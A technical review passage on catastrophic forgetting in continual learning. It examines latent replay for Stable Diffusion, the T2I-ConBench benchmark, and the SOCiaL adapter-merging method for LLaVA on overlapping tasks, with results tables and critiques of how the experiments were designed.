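Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, uses a VAE to compress each picture into a small code and runs the diffusion process on the codes. *Latent replay* stores these codes instead of pictures. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025) tests it on five concepts learned in turn: a dog, a toy, a cat, a backpack and a plushie. Each concept had 8 to 15 photographs, which were combined with 20 prompts for training.

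A code takes about 64 kilobytes and an uncompressed picture about 3 megabytes, so 480 codes fit in the space of ten pictures. The table compares the methods after training on all five concepts, averaged over ten runs. Similarity measures how closely the generated dogs match the training photographs, and forgetting is the average drop in similarity on the earlier concepts. A diversity near 1 means the images are nearly identical.

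| Method | Stored examples | Dog: similarity | Forgetting | Dog: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | None | 63.6 | 16.2 | 1.13 |
| Experience replay | 10 pictures | 65.6 | 13.6 | 1.17 |
| Latent replay | 480 codes | 77.6 | 4.8 | 1.66 |
| Latent replay, most similar codes | 480 codes | 64.6 | 18.5 | 1.10 |
| Joint training | All | 84.3 | 0.3 | 1.68 |

Latent replay did better because it stored more examples. A stored code provides the same training signal as its picture, because the diffusion network only receives codes and the VAE stays frozen. The first four concepts had at most 60 photographs between them, so a store of 480 codes almost certainly included every photograph, many of them with several prompts. The experiment therefore mostly compares keeping all the old photographs with keeping ten. The space saving is also smaller than it looks, because a picture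 stored at the usual one byte per colour value, instead of four, would take up 12 times as much space as a code, not 48 times.

Replaying the stored codes most similar to the current photographs caused more forgetting than no replay. While the model learns cats, this method may repeatedly replay the few dogs that look most like cats. By contrast, *ReConText3D* (2026), which applies replay to generators of 3D objects, found that choosing examples with widely varied text descriptions worked better than choosing at random. With the biographies, replaying one text about everyone worked better than replaying two texts about half the people. These results suggest that replay works best when it covers the variety of the old data.

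More weight on replay reduced forgetting but made the newest concept harder to learn. As the weight rose from 0.1 to 0.9, forgetting fell from 9.2 to 2.8, while similarity for the plushie fell from 79.6 to 72.2.

*T2I-ConBench* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests regularisation and measures whether a text-to-image model can still generate what it learned in pretraining after training on new tasks. The latent replay experiments with Stable Diffusion did neither. The benchmark compares ten methods, including plain sequential training, an L2 penalty, EWC, and replay of a stored 10% of each completed task. The others update only some of the weights or use versions of LoRA. The tasks teach the model particular objects (two dogs, a cat and a sneaker), animals and plants that it generates poorly, such as the quokka, and human poses.

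The benchmark also tests for forgetting that overlap can cause. After training on photographs of one dog, the model may produce that dog whenever a user asks for any dog, because the new data repeats the class in a much narrower form. The benchmark also checks whether the model can combine concepts from different tasks in one image, such as a person from one and an animal from another.

No method did best on every measure, and combining concepts from different tasks remained difficult. Even joint training failed on some tasks, so it is a less reliable estimate of the best achievable result than it was for small generators. Replay covered only the new tasks, not the pretraining data, so it did not directly protect the model's general abilities.

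### Overlapping tasks for vision-language models

In *Beyond Disjoint Tasks*, Xu, Su and colleagues argue that tasks in real sequences share images, concepts and even individual examples. They criticise methods that train a separate "expert" (here a LoRA adapter) for each task, because such methods can send similar inputs to different experts. Their main experiments use LLaVA-1.5-7B, which generates answers and captions for images. A second model, CLIP, converts the inputs into features used to choose an expert.

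LLaVA generates text, but much like a classifier, it has to infer which task an input belongs to, because the user supplies an image and a question without identifying the task. A model that generates images from noise never has to do this.

Xu and colleagues arranged six datasets into ten tasks: two of classification, three of captioning and five of answering questions. They made three versions:

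- **Version I** reuses some datasets. Task 2 has questions about scientific figures, for example, and task 5 mixes such questions with others about diagrams. The two classification tasks supposedly use classes 1–200 and 201–400 of ImageNet-R, but that dataset has only 200 classes, so it is unclear how much they share.
- **Version II** gives all tasks of the same type the same mixture of datasets, without repeating any example.
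- **Version III** uses the same mixtures as II but allows examples to repeat.

A Dirichlet split varies the overlap between tasks gradually through its concentration parameter α, but these versions do not. In version II, 14 of the 45 possible pairs of tasks have the same mixture. In the other 31, the two tasks come from different datasets and share nothing. Version III adds repeated examples but leaves the mixtures unchanged.

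The table shows average accuracy after the last task, with captions scored on a similar scale. The disjoint benchmark has six tasks instead of ten, so the ranking within each column is more informative than the changes between columns.

| Method | Disjoint | I | II | III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 50.2 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 59.5 |
| MoELoRA (experts) | 52.1 | 52.7 | 51.9 | 43.3 |
| HiDe-LLaVA (experts) | 64.2 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 38.8 |
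| SOCiaL | 72.2 | 64.5 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| Joint training | 74.8 | 70.6 | 70.5 | 62.8 |

HiDe-LLaVA was the best earlier method on the disjoint tasks but the worst method in the table on all three overlapping versions. A benchmark with only disjoint tasks can therefore favour a method that does poorly when tasks overlap.

SOCiaL, Xu and colleagues' own method, merges experts whose tasks overlap. It fits a mixture of Gaussians to the CLIP features of each task and merges two experts if at least 60% of each task's inputs fall in the region typical of the other. LoRA stores a change of weights as a product BA. Averaging the factors separately gives

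¼ (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂)

which includes the products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, mixing parts of unrelated updates. SOCiaL avoids this by averaging B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ instead, then briefly training the merged expert on the current task. It ended with six experts on version I and three on each of the others.

The strongest evidence against separate experts is that accuracy on version I fell from about 65% to 42% when Xu and colleagues raised SOCiaL's threshold from 60% to 70%, which kept overlapping experts separate.

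HiDe-LLaVA's collapse is weaker evidence. HiDe-LLaVA averaged 32% on the question tasks, hardly better than the original LLaVA's 30%. On version II, a simple router that compares an input with each task's average features chose the right task only 30% of the time. But it nearly always chose a task of the same type, whose expert had trained on the same mixture, so the mistakes should have done little harm. The collapse more likely happened because HiDe-LLaVA's way of merging adapters corrupts the weights, another problem that Xu and colleagues identify.

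They also report that SOCiaL's lead over the best earlier method, EWC, widens with overlap, from 3.1 points on version I to 4.7 on II and 9.8 on III. Almost all of the increase from II to III comes from two captioning tasks on which EWC scored about 7. The original LLaVA also scored about 7 on those tasks, but 26 on the third captioning task, which uses the same datasets. This suggests that the two tasks were set up or scored differently from the third. Without those two tasks, the lead is 3.6 points on version II and 3.8 on version III.

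EWC did better than the two expert methods on all three overlapping versions, but its penalty may have contributed little to that result. CL-MoE, which trains a single adapter on one task after another, scored 59.4 on version I, close to EWC's 61.4. The recurring datasets probably explain much of EWC's performance. None of the methods replayed stored training examples, and SOCiaL generates only CLIP features, which it uses to train its router. The benchmark therefore can't show whether regularisation or replay works better when tasks overlap.

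None of these studies measures forgetting at several degrees of overlap with everything else held fixed. Marek and colleagues came close by pretraining small models on different proportions of English and Spanish, which would vary the overlap with later training on Spanish. But they did this to show the limits of a small model's capacity, not to test how overlap affects forgetting.
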